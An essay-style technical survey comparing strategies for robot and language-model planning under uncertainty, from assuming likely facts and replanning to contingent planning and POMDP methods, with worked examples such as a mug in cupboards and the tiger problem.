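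A robot that planned only as far as the first door would have wasted the trip and the opened door too. The guess added only the failed grasp, and it saved a round of planning. If both robots try the cupboards in the order A, B, C, they compare as follows:

| Mug is in | Probability | Actions, assuming | Actions, looking first | Plans, assuming | Plans, looking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
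| B | 0.3 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.2 | 11 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | | 7.1 | 6.4 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

On average, assuming the likely facts reduces the number of plans by 0.8 but causes 0.7 more failed grasps. This is worthwhile if planning requires a slow call to a language model and a failed grasp takes a few seconds.

The robot can do better still by comparing what it sees after each action with what the plan predicts, as FF-Replan does. It would detect the empty shelf as soon as it opened the door, skip the grasp and replan. It would average 6.4 actions and 1.7 plans, the better figure for each. The comparison must use a method that needs little computation, such as an object detector, because querying a language model about every image would cancel the saving.

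The repair also has to record what went wrong. A robot that drops a block can try again, but a shelf that was empty a moment ago is still empty. If the robot left the mug's assumed location in the file, the planner would send it back to A. The language model Gemini-3-Flash sometimes made this mistake in Huang and colleagues' navigation tests, listing a connection between two rooms after observing that it didn't exist.

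### Mistakes that the agent cannot repair

The result changes if a thin glass stands in A whenever the mug isn't there, and the robot must bring the mug without breaking anything. A robot that reaches in without looking then breaks the glass half the time, and no new plan can undo that.

Comparing the view with the plan would save the glass if the robot could see the shelf from where it stood. But if the robot had to take an extra action to see it, such as raising the camera, the planner would leave that action out, because the file lists the mug's guessed location as a fact. This amounts to setting p = 1. The expected loss from going ahead, (1 − p)L, is then zero however much the glass is worth, so checking the guess can't reduce it.

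The broken glass is a dead end, a state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out when dead ends put replanning at a disadvantage. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), an informal account of their work, gives three conditions. There must be more than one route to the goal, the agent's choices must affect which route it takes, and one of those choices must make a dead end more likely than another. Both must also leave some chance of success, since even a planner that ignores probabilities will reject a choice that cannot succeed. If luck alone determines the route, or every route is equally likely to lead to a dead end, careful planning can't improve the agent's chance of success.

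In one example, a person is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, somebody will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down without it is quicker but carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action assumes the climb will succeed and chooses it. All-outcomes determinization also leads to the climb if the planner looks for the shortest plan, because the planner can select the outcome in which the person survives.

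The planner can avoid this mistake by giving each outcome a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. Adding these penalties is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total penalty follows the single most likely course of events. Surviving the climb has a penalty of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, and calling for help has none, so the planner calls for help. But this method counts only one of the ways an action might succeed. Suppose one action leads to either of two safe outcomes, each with probability 0.5, while another is safe with probability 0.6 and fatal otherwise. The planner scores the first at 0.5 and the second at 0.6, so it chooses the second, even though the first is always safe.

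FF-Replan did badly on the competition problems that contained such traps. In one, setting down a block could set off an explosion that destroyed the table. The single-outcome version succeeded in 3 of 30 attempts and the all-outcomes version in 5. Every other planner scored zero, including those that took account of the probabilities but couldn't finish the calculation.

In another problem, a driver had two routes, only one of which had spare tyres along the way, and a flat tyre without a spare ended the trip. Both versions of FF-Replan arrived in 7 of 30 attempts, while one rival arrived every time. In a variant where the driver could also phone for a spare, at a penalty, both versions arrived in all 30 attempts. A way to recover was enough for a planner that ignored the risk to arrive every time, though the arrival counts don't show how often it incurred the penalty.

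Defenders of replanning can answer that many household and web tasks are like the second version. A robot can shut a cupboard it opened by mistake, and Huang and colleagues point out that a web agent can often undo a wrong click. They recommend more caution for tasks such as running a laboratory protocol, where a failed step may be irreversible. The competition results don't show how common dead ends are in practice, and Yoon and colleagues themselves attribute much of FF-Replan's success to problems that didn't test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. Mausam and colleagues list lost opportunities as a separate weakness of replanning. Even without dead ends, the person who wanted the mug may have left by the time the robot finds it.

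An agent can also keep the fast planner but test actions in simulation before taking them. Yoon and colleagues simulated each possible next action many times, let FF-Replan choose the actions that followed, and compared the average results. A risky action goes wrong in some of these simulations. Their prototype did significantly better than plain FF-Replan on the 2006 version of the exploding blocks, but it needed the probabilities that determinization discards.

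### Mistakes that cause no error

A wrong assumption triggers a repair only if a later step in the plan depends on it. A wrong guess about where the mug is makes the grasp fail, but some facts matter only to the person who gave the instruction, and wrong guesses about those can go undetected. In one of Xiao and colleagues' tests, a robot had to deliver a zero-sugar drink. Similar cans were in the fridge, on the coffee table and on the kitchen island, but only the one on the island was sugar-free. The robot guessed that the can in the fridge was right, picked it up, examined it and rejected it. If it had treated the guess as a fact, every action would have worked, and it would have delivered the wrong drink without replanning.

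Some tasks reveal a wrong assumption later than others. In Huang and colleagues' navigation task, plans named both a direction and the room the agent expected to enter, but the simulator followed only the direction. The agents that planned on assumptions, which used Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, entered a different room from the one in the plan in 809 of 3,953 rounds of planning. In all but four of these 809 rounds, the simulator rejected a later move in the same plan, so the mistake was usually hidden for only a step. Navigation exposes mistakes quickly because each move depends on where the last one ended. By contrast, a robot can carry a drink whether or not it contains sugar, so carrying it would not expose a wrong assumption about the sugar.

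Making "the can must be sugar-free" a precondition of delivery would not help by itself, because the assumed fact in the file would satisfy it. The robot needs to make an observation that could contradict the file, and the planner must be designed to favor plans that include one. Xiao and colleagues do this by penalizing actions that rely on unverified guesses.

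## The case for acting only on what has been observed

A planner that penalizes unverified guesses will still act on a guess that is likely enough to be right. A stricter planner forbids this and lets the robot reach into cupboard A only when the robot knows the mug is there. If the robot has observed every fact its plan depends on, the plan can't fail because of a mistaken assumption, though the gripper may still slip, or somebody may move the mug after the robot has looked.

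This strictness makes most sense when mistakes are serious. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) gives the example of starting to repair an electrical device without being sure that the power is off. If a check costs 4 and a mistake costs 20,000, the earlier threshold rule allows an agent to act without checking only if it is at least 99.98% sure. Few agents can tell a 99.9% chance from a 99.99% one, so it is simpler and safer to check every time.

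### Actions that work in every possible state

Contingent planning builds this rule into the planner, which keeps a list of all the states the world might be in, usually without probabilities. *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (Blumenthal and Shani, 2023) defines an action as applicable only if its preconditions hold in every state on the list. The list for the mug has three states at first. The robot may go to A and open it, because it can do both wherever the mug is. It may not pick up the mug from A, because in two of the three states the mug is somewhere else. Sensing actions, such as looking at a shelf, remove from the list every state inconsistent with what the robot sees.

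The robot can establish a fact without observing it directly. Once it has found A and B empty, the only remaining state has the mug in C, so the planner can include picking it up there before the robot has looked. But if the mug is in the dishwasher, even the strict planner will send the robot to C on the false belief that the mug is there.

Sometimes inference is the only way to learn a fact. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (Brafman and Shani, 2014) uses a grid on which an agent must avoid squares that contain monsters. The agent can't see the monsters, but it can smell them from any adjacent square. Suppose it stands at column 2, row 2, and knows that there is a monster either in the square above it or in the square to its right. Smelling from there is useless, because the smell is the same either way. The agent has to walk to a square that is adjacent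 to only one of them.

A planner also needs to distinguish finding out a fact from making it true. If a PDDL file gave "look into A" the effect (at mug cupboard-a), the planner would treat looking into A as a way to put the mug there. Draper and colleagues avoid this by describing an action's changes to the world separately from the report it returns. In their factory example, inspecting a part changes nothing and returns "ok" or "bad". Later steps can depend on the report, so the robot ships the part only after "ok" and rejects it only after "bad".

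The strict rule would fail in their factory. The sensor sometimes misses a blemish, so a planner that required certainty could never ship anything. Draper and colleagues instead accept any plan whose probability of success reaches a chosen threshold. Here the threshold is 0.8, and the plan reaches about 0.92, allowing for the chance that painting fails. However, their planner could solve only very small problems and could not account for the cost of an inspection.

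### How large the plan becomes

Brafman and Shani define a contingent plan as a tree of actions that splits wherever an observation could have more than one result. The tree for the mug starts with going to A and opening it. If the mug is there, the robot picks it up, goes to the person and hands it over. If not, the robot goes to B and opens it. If the mug is in B, the robot delivers it from there. Otherwise, the robot goes to C, opens it and delivers the mug from there, with no further split because only one possibility remains. The tree contains 15 actions, although the robot never carries out more than nine.

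The plan has only three branches because the mug can be in only one cupboard. The number of branches grows much faster when the unknowns are independent. Suppose a robot must cook dinner from whatever it finds, and each of n ingredients may or may not be in the house. Each check doubles the number of branches, so n checks produce 2^n. Twenty ingredients produce more than a million branches, and the plan needs all of them if every combination calls for a different dinner.

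Some plans can avoid the duplication. A robot that checks twenty plates and washes each dirty one has a clean plate after every check, so its next step can be the same whether or not the plate was dirty. Draper and colleagues' plans allow this, because a step with no condition attached, such as notifying the supervisor, follows either report. This shortcut is not available for every problem. *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (2024) cites a proof by Rintanen that planning under partial observability is 2-EXP-complete when actions can also have uncertain effects. In the worst case, the time needed grows as an exponential of an exponential of the problem's size.

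Another way to limit the tree is to allow only one split. In *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026), the agent simulates many possible futures and sorts them into two groups by what it will observe at a chosen moment. For each group, it either keeps its main plan or changes to an alternative. One split is enough for an agent that must check a switch and then walk to the open door, but the mug example needs two.

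### Plans that work without looking

Conformant planning requires the same certainty but uses no observations. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) defines a conformant plan as a single sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting state. If a robot must leave all three cupboards shut and doesn't know which are open, it can push every door. This wastes a few pushes but needs no sensor or branches.

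The mug problem has no conformant plan, because the robot may not reach into any cupboard until it has ruled out the other two. *Answer Set Planning* (2022) gives another example, in which a security robot must make sure that a window is locked. The robot knows that the window is shut, but not whether it is locked. Only an unlocked window can be pushed, so the one action the robot can take in both cases is to flip the lock. This locks an unlocked window and unlocks a locked one, so however often the robot does it, the window ends up unlocked in one of the two cases. If the robot can first check whether the window is locked, it needs at most one flip.

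### Planning one path through the tree

A robot can also avoid building the whole tree by planning a single path and replanning when an observation does not fit that path. Brafman and Shani's planner, SDR (Sample, Determinize, Replan), picks one possible state, such as the mug being in A, and plans as if every observation will match that state.

SDR resembles assuming and repairing, but it distinguishes between the mug being in A and the robot knowing that it is. The robot must know this before picking up the mug, so the plan has to include a look into A, even if the robot must first raise its camera to see the shelf. To save time, SDR plans with only a sample of the possible states, so before each action it checks that the preconditions hold in every possible state and replans if they don't.

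Brafman and Shani prove that a version of SDR that considers every possible state will reach any reachable goal, under certain assumptions about how the states connect. Real tasks may not meet the assumptions of such planners. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) lists four that fail for a rover on the Moon: that its records of the starting state are correct, that its actions always work, that sensing takes no time, and that it can never reach a dead end. A rover can know that the preconditions of every action in its search are met and still reach a dead end by running down its battery.

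### Language models that take one step at a time

The step-by-step style of language-model agent goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which had a model write out its reasoning between actions and read the result of each action before choosing the next. The paper tested this with Google's PaLM-540B on ALFWorld, a text-based household game where the agent must find and use objects in a home that can have 50 or more locations. With the best of six prompts, ReAct completed 71% of the games, compared with 45% for the best prompt that left out the reasoning. In one failed game, the agent without reasoning kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain it.

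Frequent observation reduced invented facts. Yao and colleagues examined 200 attempts at HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures when the model reasoned only from memory, and none when it used ReAct to search Wikipedia. But 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, and another 47% came from reasoning errors, which included repeating the same steps. Overall, ReAct answered 27.4% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 29.4% for reasoning from memory.

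A mixed method did better than either. The model first answered from memory several times, and searched only if no answer came up in at least half of the attempts. This raised the score to 34.2%. On FEVER, a fact-checking test, it scored 64.6%, compared with 60.9% for ReAct. On these tasks, searching only when unsure worked better than searching every time, although part of the gain came from taking a majority vote.

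*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for ReAct's success, attributing its performance on tasks such as ALFWorld to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task. It reports that changes as small as using synonyms in the examples could disrupt that performance. If so, the ALFWorld scores are weak evidence for alternating between reasoning and acting.

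### Writing down only what the agent has seen

ReAct has no rule against acting on an unobserved fact. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Gong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a rule with its PDDLego+ system. The language model writes its observations into PDDL files, and an ordinary planning program chooses the actions. Because the known facts are rarely enough to reach the goal, the model also sets a subgoal within reach, such as entering a room it hasn't visited. The agent carries out the plan, and the model adds the new observations to the files and sets the next subgoal.

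In PDDLego+, the model must also write the preconditions and effects of each action, given only the action's name and parameters. The earlier *PDDLEGO* (2024) was given these definitions. If the planning program finds no plan or the simulator rejects an action, PDDLego+ shows the model the error message and gives it up to five attempts to correct the files.

Gong and colleagues compared PDDLego+ with having the same model choose each action directly, with up to five retries after an error. With OpenAI's o3-mini, PDDLego+ succeeded in 86% of trials on CoinCollector, a search for a coin in up to 11 rooms, compared with 52% for direct choice. On ALFWorld, it succeeded in 38%, compared with 5%. Its success rate on CoinCollector was about the same with 11 rooms as with three.

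The advantage on ALFWorld was much smaller with other models. PDDLego+ scored 19% with DeepSeek-R1, against 17% for direct choice, and 7% with GPT-4.1, against 5%. Gong and colleagues write that PDDLego+ beat direct choice with every model on ALFWorld, but their appendix shows a tie with o4-mini, at 4 successes in 20 trials each. They say they don't claim universal superiority for the method.

These trials provide little evidence about errors with serious consequences, where caution should help most. When the simulator rejected an action, it undid the whole current plan, so the model only had to try again. Gong and colleagues also replaced vague messages such as "Nothing happens" with specific ones, for example that a door was closed. Real robots often can't undo a failed plan or get such specific feedback.

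The files also contained unobserved facts. Despite an instruction to write only what it saw, o3-mini sometimes added objects, such as a wine bottle in a cabinet, and the planner then produced plans that failed. The model also left out rooms it had already seen, so the agent explored them again. *MemPlan* (2026) uses the model only to turn each observation into candidate facts. A separate program accepts a fact only if it uses a known relation, the right types of object, and objects that are either known or marked as placeholders. This check would catch an unknown wine bottle, but it could still accept a false statement that a known mug is in a known cupboard.

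### Testing what actions do

Observing a scene fully doesn't tell a robot what its own actions will do. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, give the example of a robot arm whose controller shifts every movement by a fixed amount. The robot can see the target and still miss it every time. In their system, InfoSeeker, a language model begins each round with diagnostic trials, such as moving the arm to several positions and measuring where it ends up. The model summarizes what it has learned, writes a plan for the task and carries it out. If the plan fails, the model uses the results in the next round of trials and planning.

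Fang and Ke compared InfoSeeker with ReAct and three other planning methods, allowing each up to 100 actions per task. The table shows success rates when Fang and Ke changed what the actions did or hid part of the starting state. "Best other" is the highest score among the other four methods.

| Altered task | InfoSeeker, Gemini Flash 2.0 | Best other, Gemini Flash 2.0 | InfoSeeker, GPT-4o | Best other, GPT-4o |
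|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm with shifted movements | 80% | 6% | 22% | 12% |
| Robot with reversed controls | 46% | 18% | 44% | 8% |
| Mixing paint in a dirty container | 80% | 60% | 78% | 76% |
| Mixing paint from mislabelled tubes | 14% | 6% | 36% | 10% |
| Building one stack of blocks | 62% | 22% | 34% | 20% |
| Building several stacks of blocks | 34% | 36% | 26% | 50% |

The 74-point gain in Fang and Ke's abstract comes from the robot arm task with Gemini Flash 2.0. With GPT-4o, the gain was 10 points. They write that InfoSeeker consistently beat every other method on the altered tasks, but InfoSeeker lost on the several-stacks task with both models, by 24 points with GPT-4o.

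The hidden fact in both block tasks was whether the robot was already holding a block in its store. The method that beat InfoSeeker on several stacks writes a new plan after each failure. Hiding the store changed its score little on that task, from 42% to 36% with Gemini Flash 2.0 and from 48% to 50% with GPT-4o. On the single stack, hiding the store cut its score from 86% to zero with Gemini Flash 2.0 and from 56% to 4% with GPT-4o. InfoSeeker therefore helped on the task where hiding the store hurt the other method. On several stacks, InfoSeeker's trials had little to correct and still used some of the 100 actions.

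Even when warned that conditions might be uncertain, the best of the other methods reached only 28% on the single stack, compared with 62% for InfoSeeker. Fang and Ke acknowledge that InfoSeeker's summaries could mislead it, because the model sometimes drew wrong or irrelevant lessons from its trials.

### Where to look first

Under a rule against acting on unobserved facts, the robot still has to guess where the mug is, and the guess determines where it searches. It knows the preconditions for opening cupboards A, B and C equally well, so the rule allows it to open any of them.

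These systems choose their guesses in different ways. SDR picks its assumed state arbitrarily, so it might send the robot to C first. K-planner, a similar program that Brafman and Shani describe, lets the planner choose the most convenient sensor reading, which would send the robot to the cupboard that is easiest to reach. Gong and colleagues' prompt for CoinCollector forbids the model to invent anything, but lets it assume that there is a room behind a closed door. In one successful trial, the model named such a room "unknown-north" and made reaching it the subgoal. Without that assumption, there would have been no reason to open the door.

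ReAct relies on the model's common sense, for example that a desk lamp is probably on a desk, shelf or dresser. Yao and colleagues also tested a version whose written reasoning covered only what the agent had observed and what it still had to do. That version's best score on ALFWorld was 53%, compared with 71% for the full method. Many of its attempts went wrong because the model couldn't work out where an object was likely to be, though it also had trouble dividing the goal into steps.

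Defenders of caution can reply that a wrong guess about where to look does less damage than a wrong guess about what is there. A robot that opens C first and finds it empty has lost a trip, while reaching blindly into A may break a glass. Huang and colleagues found that cautious language-model planners made fewer failed attempts, though they needed more model calls.

The reply works only if looking takes little effort and is safe. Otherwise the search order matters. If the mug is more likely to be in A than in C, a planner that records only which states are possible can't use that difference to decide where to look first.

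## The case for planning over a probability distribution

A planner that gives each possible state a probability can use that difference. It can also act on a fact that is likely enough and check one that isn't. The earlier threshold rule, p < 1 − c/L, covers this choice for one fact and one check, while a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) handles any number of facts, checks and later steps. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought the method into artificial intelligence from operations research.

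### What the model contains

To set up a POMDP, somebody has to specify seven things:

| Part | In the mug example |
|---|---|
| States | Where the mug and the robot are, which doors are open, what the gripper holds |
| Actions | Go, open, look, pick up, hand over |
| Observations | The robot sees the mug, or doesn't |
| Transition probabilities | How likely each action is to lead from one state to another |
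| Observation probabilities | How likely the robot is to see the mug on a shelf if it is there |
| Rewards | Points for delivering the mug, minus the cost of each action |
| Initial belief | 0.5 for cupboard A, 0.3 for B, 0.2 for C |

The robot chooses its actions from its belief b, because it can't see the state. After it takes action a and observes o, the new probability of each state s' is

b'(s') = P(o | s', a) × Σ_s P(s' | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a).

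The sum gives the probability of each state after the action. The first factor gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the robot looks into A and sees no mug, but its camera misses a mug 20% of the time. Looking doesn't move the mug, so the sum equals the old belief. A's weight falls to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, while B and C stay at 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing by the total of 0.6 gives probabilities of 0.17 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.33 for C. If the camera never missed a mug, A's probability would be zero.

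The best action comes from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a belief when t actions remain:

V_t(b) = max_a [ R(b, a) + γ Σ_o P(o | b, a) V_{t−1}(b') ].

R(b, a) is the average immediate reward for action a, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 on later rewards. Looking usually has a negative immediate reward, but each observation leads to a different new belief b', and the agent can choose the best next action for each belief. Looking therefore raises the average of the later values, just as it raised the first term in Howard's formula. The equation has no separate term for information, which would count this benefit twice.

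### The tiger problem

*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) illustrates this with a classic puzzle. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger, and at first doesn't know which is which. Opening the treasure's door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and correctly indicates which door hides the tiger 85% of the time.

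Sounds from opposite sides cancel out, so all that matters is how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other.

| Lead | Probability that the tiger is on that side | Value of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

Suppose the game ends when a door opens and there is no discount. Waiting for a lead of two takes 2.7 listens on average and leaves an average profit of 4.0. Waiting for a lead of three takes 4.2 listens and leaves 5.2, while waiting for four leaves only 4.2, so the agent should open at a lead of three. In Lauri and colleagues' version, a new round starts after each opening, so time spent listening delays the next treasure. An agent that wants the most reward per action should open at a lead of two, which earns 1.08 per action, compared with 0.98 for a lead of three.

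Both earlier approaches do badly here. An agent that assumes a location for the tiger opens a door at once and loses 45 on average. An agent that acts only on facts it is certain of never opens a door, because no number of sounds can make it certain where the tiger is, and it loses 1 each time it listens.

The second sound shows why the agent has to think several steps ahead. After one sound, opening a door is worth −6.5. Suppose the agent listens once more and must then open a door. The two sounds agree with probability 0.745, which makes opening worth 6.7. If they disagree, opening is worth −45 again. The average is still −6.5, so the second sound has no value by itself, and listening for it reduces the reward by 1. Listening again is worthwhile only because the agent may go on to listen a third time. The earlier plan with two doubtful facts had the same property.

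### Searching forward from the current belief

Planning further ahead soon requires a lot of computation. A plan for the tiger problem consists of an action and, for each sound the agent might hear, a plan for the remaining steps. There are 3 plans of one step, 27 of two, 2,187 of three and more than 14 million of four. Exact methods discard most of these as they go, but Lauri and colleagues still recommend them only for problems with up to a few dozen states.

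Online planners save work by planning only from the current belief. They build a tree of possible actions and observations, take the best first action, observe the result and start again. But a full tree for the tiger problem has six branches per step, or about 60 million after ten steps, so modern planners explore only a sample of the tree. The widely used POMCP repeatedly draws a state from the belief and simulates a sequence of actions from it. It keeps an average score for each action and uses most of its simulations on actions that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. DESPOT fixes a set of random scenarios in advance and builds only the branches that occur in them.

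Given unlimited time, both approach the best policy. With limited time, POMCP tends to undervalue information whose benefit comes late. Pokharel tested this with a robot that starts in one of two identical hallways. Each hallway leads to a prize worth 100 on one side and a trap worth −100 on the other, and the sides are swapped between the hallways. A side passage ends at a spot where the robot can tell which hallway it is in. This information helps only if the robot later turns the right way, at least eight moves after getting it. Few simulations include both the detour and the right turn, so the detour's average score stays low and POMCP gives it even fewer simulations.

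Over 100 runs, POMCP never entered the side passage and averaged 4.9 points out of a possible 88. When Pokharel added a bonus for actions that reduce uncertainty, the average rose to 82.4. Starting the robot one move from the informative spot didn't help plain POMCP, which averaged −36, while the version with the bonus averaged 89.9. In a longer hallway, the robot reached the prize in 95% of runs with the bonus and 62% without it, but the bonus made it wander so much that its discounted score was slightly lower than plain POMCP's.

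The bonus makes up for a shortage of simulations, since a full solution of the Bellman equation would include the detour even without the bonus. It also rewards certainty about facts that don't affect any decision, although Pokharel's bonus shrinks as simulations accumulate. The hallway was the only environment tested.

### Planning as if the truth were about to come out

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, used a shortcut called QMDP that takes much less computation. For each state s and action a, it calculates Q(s, a), the total reward for taking a now and seeing the true state at every step afterwards. It then picks the action with the highest average, Σ_s b(s) Q(s, a). In effect, QMDP assumes that all uncertainty will end after the next action, whatever it is, so it gives observations no value.

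QMDP plays the one-round tiger game perfectly. It values listening at −1 + 10 = 9, because it assumes the agent will then know where the treasure is. Listening therefore beats opening a door until the agent has heard the tiger behind one door three more times than behind the other, when opening is worth 9.4. But QMDP would value listening at 9 even if the sound carried no information. If the agent can also wait, with no penalty and without hearing anything, QMDP values waiting at 0 + 10 = 10. This is more than the value of listening, or of opening a door at any belief short of certainty, so the agent waits forever.

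*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) makes the stronger claim that QMDP will never listen in the tiger problem, and neither will hindsight optimization, which solves a problem for each possible truth and averages the results. In the paper's version, the reward is 100 for finding the treasure, 0 for finding the tiger and −1 for listening, which is always right. By the paper's own formula, listening scores 99 and each door scores 50, so both methods listen.

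An action that is second best in every state can have the best average across states. Each door scores 100 in one state and 0 in the other, while listening scores 99 in both, so listening can have the best average even though it is never the best action when the agent knows where the tiger is. Arora and colleagues conclude that these methods can't choose listening, but they are wrong to infer this from its rank in each single state, because the methods compare averages.

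Their other example supports them better. A drone must fly to a car hidden somewhere on a three-by-three grid. Moving to an empty cell costs 1, climbing to see the whole grid costs 2, and reaching the car earns 100. Suppose the drone starts in the middle and the car is equally likely to be in any of the other eight cells. QMDP assumes the drone will learn the car's location after its next action, whatever that action is. Under that assumption, moving north is worth 98 on average and climbing 97.5, so QMDP moves north, although climbing really would reveal the car and moving usually wouldn't. So these methods sometimes gather information, but only when the action that provides it looks good for another reason.

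Planners also use QMDP's values as initial estimates to guide a more thorough search, where these values can again fail to reflect the benefit of a distant observation. In *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning*, Shani (2024) proposes basing the estimate on a rough plan instead. This plan assumes the most likely state is the true one, but keeps the contingent planner's rule that an action's preconditions must hold in every state still possible. It therefore has to include the observations that rule out the other states.

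Shani tested this in a maze where crossing some cells usually fails and the agent can learn which cells are easy by visiting a few lookout points. On the larger maze, the search took fewer than 150 rounds with the new estimate and more than 10,000 with any of the others. It took 3.8 seconds with the new estimate and 53.7 with QMDP. On a simpler task, where the agent could find out what it needed without a detour, QMDP was faster, taking 0.2 seconds while the new estimate took 8.3.

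### Letting a language model supply the belief

These planners need a list of possible states and a probability for each, which nobody can write down in advance for every kitchen. In Tru-POMDP, Tang and colleagues get both from a language model, which builds a three-level tree of guesses. The first level covers which objects the instruction calls for, the second where each should end up, and the third where each hidden object is now. The model gives confidence scores to its guesses at the first and third levels, and the planner multiplies the scores along each path. For a party, the model might give 0.6 to crisps and cups, 0.7 to the crisps being in the pantry and 0.5 to the cups being in cupboard A. The state that combines these three guesses gets a weight of 0.21 before the planner rescales all the weights to sum to 1.

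Multiplying treats the locations of different objects as independent, so the weights are wrong when one object's location is a clue to another's. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a different structure.

If the guesses that survive a new observation have a total weight w below 0.3, the planner queries the model for more guesses, using the robot's full history of actions and observations. The new guesses share the remaining weight, 1 − w. The planner can therefore still consider the dishwasher after the robot has found all three cupboards empty.

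This refill departs from Bayes' rule. Suppose the robot had reserved a probability of 0.05 for places not on its list, and then ruled out 80% of the list. Bayes' rule would raise the 0.05 to about 0.21. Tru-POMDP would assign 0.8 to the new guesses, some of which may repeat the survivors. If slightly more than 0.3 had survived, it would have assigned nothing to new guesses.

DESPOT then searches for the best next action, considering only objects and places that appear in the guesses. To estimate what happens beyond the end of its search tree, it follows a simple strategy that a language model wrote once, as a C++ program, for all tasks of this kind. An earlier system, LLM-MCTS, calls the language model repeatedly during the search. It also needs a complete list of objects in advance and models uncertainty only about their locations.

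Tang and colleagues tested these systems on 300 tasks in five simulated kitchens, using GPT-4.1 throughout. Each kitchen had up to 40 places to put things, up to 29 of which started closed. Each task gave the robot a vague instruction and required it to move two to eight objects within 25 to 35 steps and ten minutes of planning. For scoring, they cut the penalty for an impossible action from 100 points to 25, which lowers the threshold for opening a container first from 95% to 80%.

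Tru-POMDP had the highest success rate and used the fewest tokens. On tasks with three or more objects, ReAct and Reflexion, a version of ReAct that reviews its own failures, each succeeded less than 20% of the time. Adding a fuller description of the task to their prompts raised both to around 40%. LLM-MCTS ran out of time on every task, so its result reflects its speed and is weak evidence about the quality of its decisions.

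They also removed parts of Tru-POMDP one at a time:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Keep only the likeliest guess | Substantially worse |
| Ask for a new set of guesses at every step | Worse on hard tasks, with up to three times the planning time |
| Ask for all the guesses at once, as a flat list | Worse than keeping only the likeliest guess |
| Replace the written strategy with random actions | Much worse |
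| Give GPT-4.1 the weighted guesses and let it choose the action | Lowest success rate and reward, second-longest planning time |

The drop with a single guess is direct evidence for planning over a distribution. The flat list result shows that the benefit depends on the quality of the guesses, since a robot with a bad distribution did worse than one that committed to its best guess. Tang and colleagues attribute this poor result to hallucination. The last change suggests that the search itself matters, because GPT-4.1 had the same probabilities and used them badly.

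The tasks may have favored the method because Tang and colleagues used a language model to help create them and placed the objects according to common sense. GPT-4.1's guesses may therefore be more accurate in these kitchens than in real ones.

### Looking, grasping or giving up

Tang and colleagues' robot sees everything in an open container perfectly. In *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (Koh, Dinesh and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm has to find a particular object, which may be inside or outside a container, behind something else, or not there. It can look from two other viewpoints, uncover the container, grasp an object, or defer (stop without grasping anything).

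For each object the robot has detected, the belief includes the probability that it is the target and inside the container, and the probability that it is the target and outside. The belief also covers the possibilities that the target is present but not yet detected, and that it is absent. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, answers questions about each object's colour, shape, markings and position. The planner treats these answers as noisy sensor readings and interprets them using how often each combination of answers came up for targets and for other objects in earlier runs, rather than the model's own confidence.

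It also gives less weight to repeated answers about the same object, because a model that misreads a label once may well misread it again. In the tiger problem, two agreeing sounds make opening a door worth 6.7 only if their errors are independent. If the second sound just repeats the first, the true value is still −6.5, the same as after one sound.

The planner compares the expected cost of each option up to three looks ahead. A new viewpoint costs 0.004 or 0.005, removing the cover costs 0.16, a wrong grasp costs about 1, and deferring costs 0.8 if the target is present. Koh and colleagues set these costs by trial and error during development. Under these costs, a robot that is sure the target is present but has no ways left to look would grasp a candidate with a 25% chance of being the target rather than defer. However, a separate rule allows a grasp only when a single candidate remains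 plausible.

In simulation, the robot succeeded in 19 of 25 episodes with Koh and colleagues' method, and in 12 with the best of the four other methods they adapted to the same robot. Only their method succeeded at least once in all five kinds of scene. With so few episodes, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 57% to 88% for their method and from 30% to 67% for the next best.

The tests with parts removed complicate the case for calculating the value of looking. In one variant, the planner assumed that it would see the same things whichever hypothesis was true, so it could not predict that a look would tell them apart. This variant succeeded in 21 episodes, two more than the full system. The penalty for looking was so small that the robot may have had little to gain from predicting which looks would help. Removing the rule about plausible candidates left the number of successes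 at 19. Removing the option to defer cut it to 13, mainly because deferring was the only correct response when the target was absent.

On a real arm, the robot succeeded in all 20 ordinary trials. It also recovered in all five trials in which Koh and colleagues made the software report a failed grasp. When the software instead reported a failed change of viewpoint, the robot deferred all five times, although the target was there. The planner doesn't allow the robot to repeat a look within an episode.

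### Computation and hand-built models

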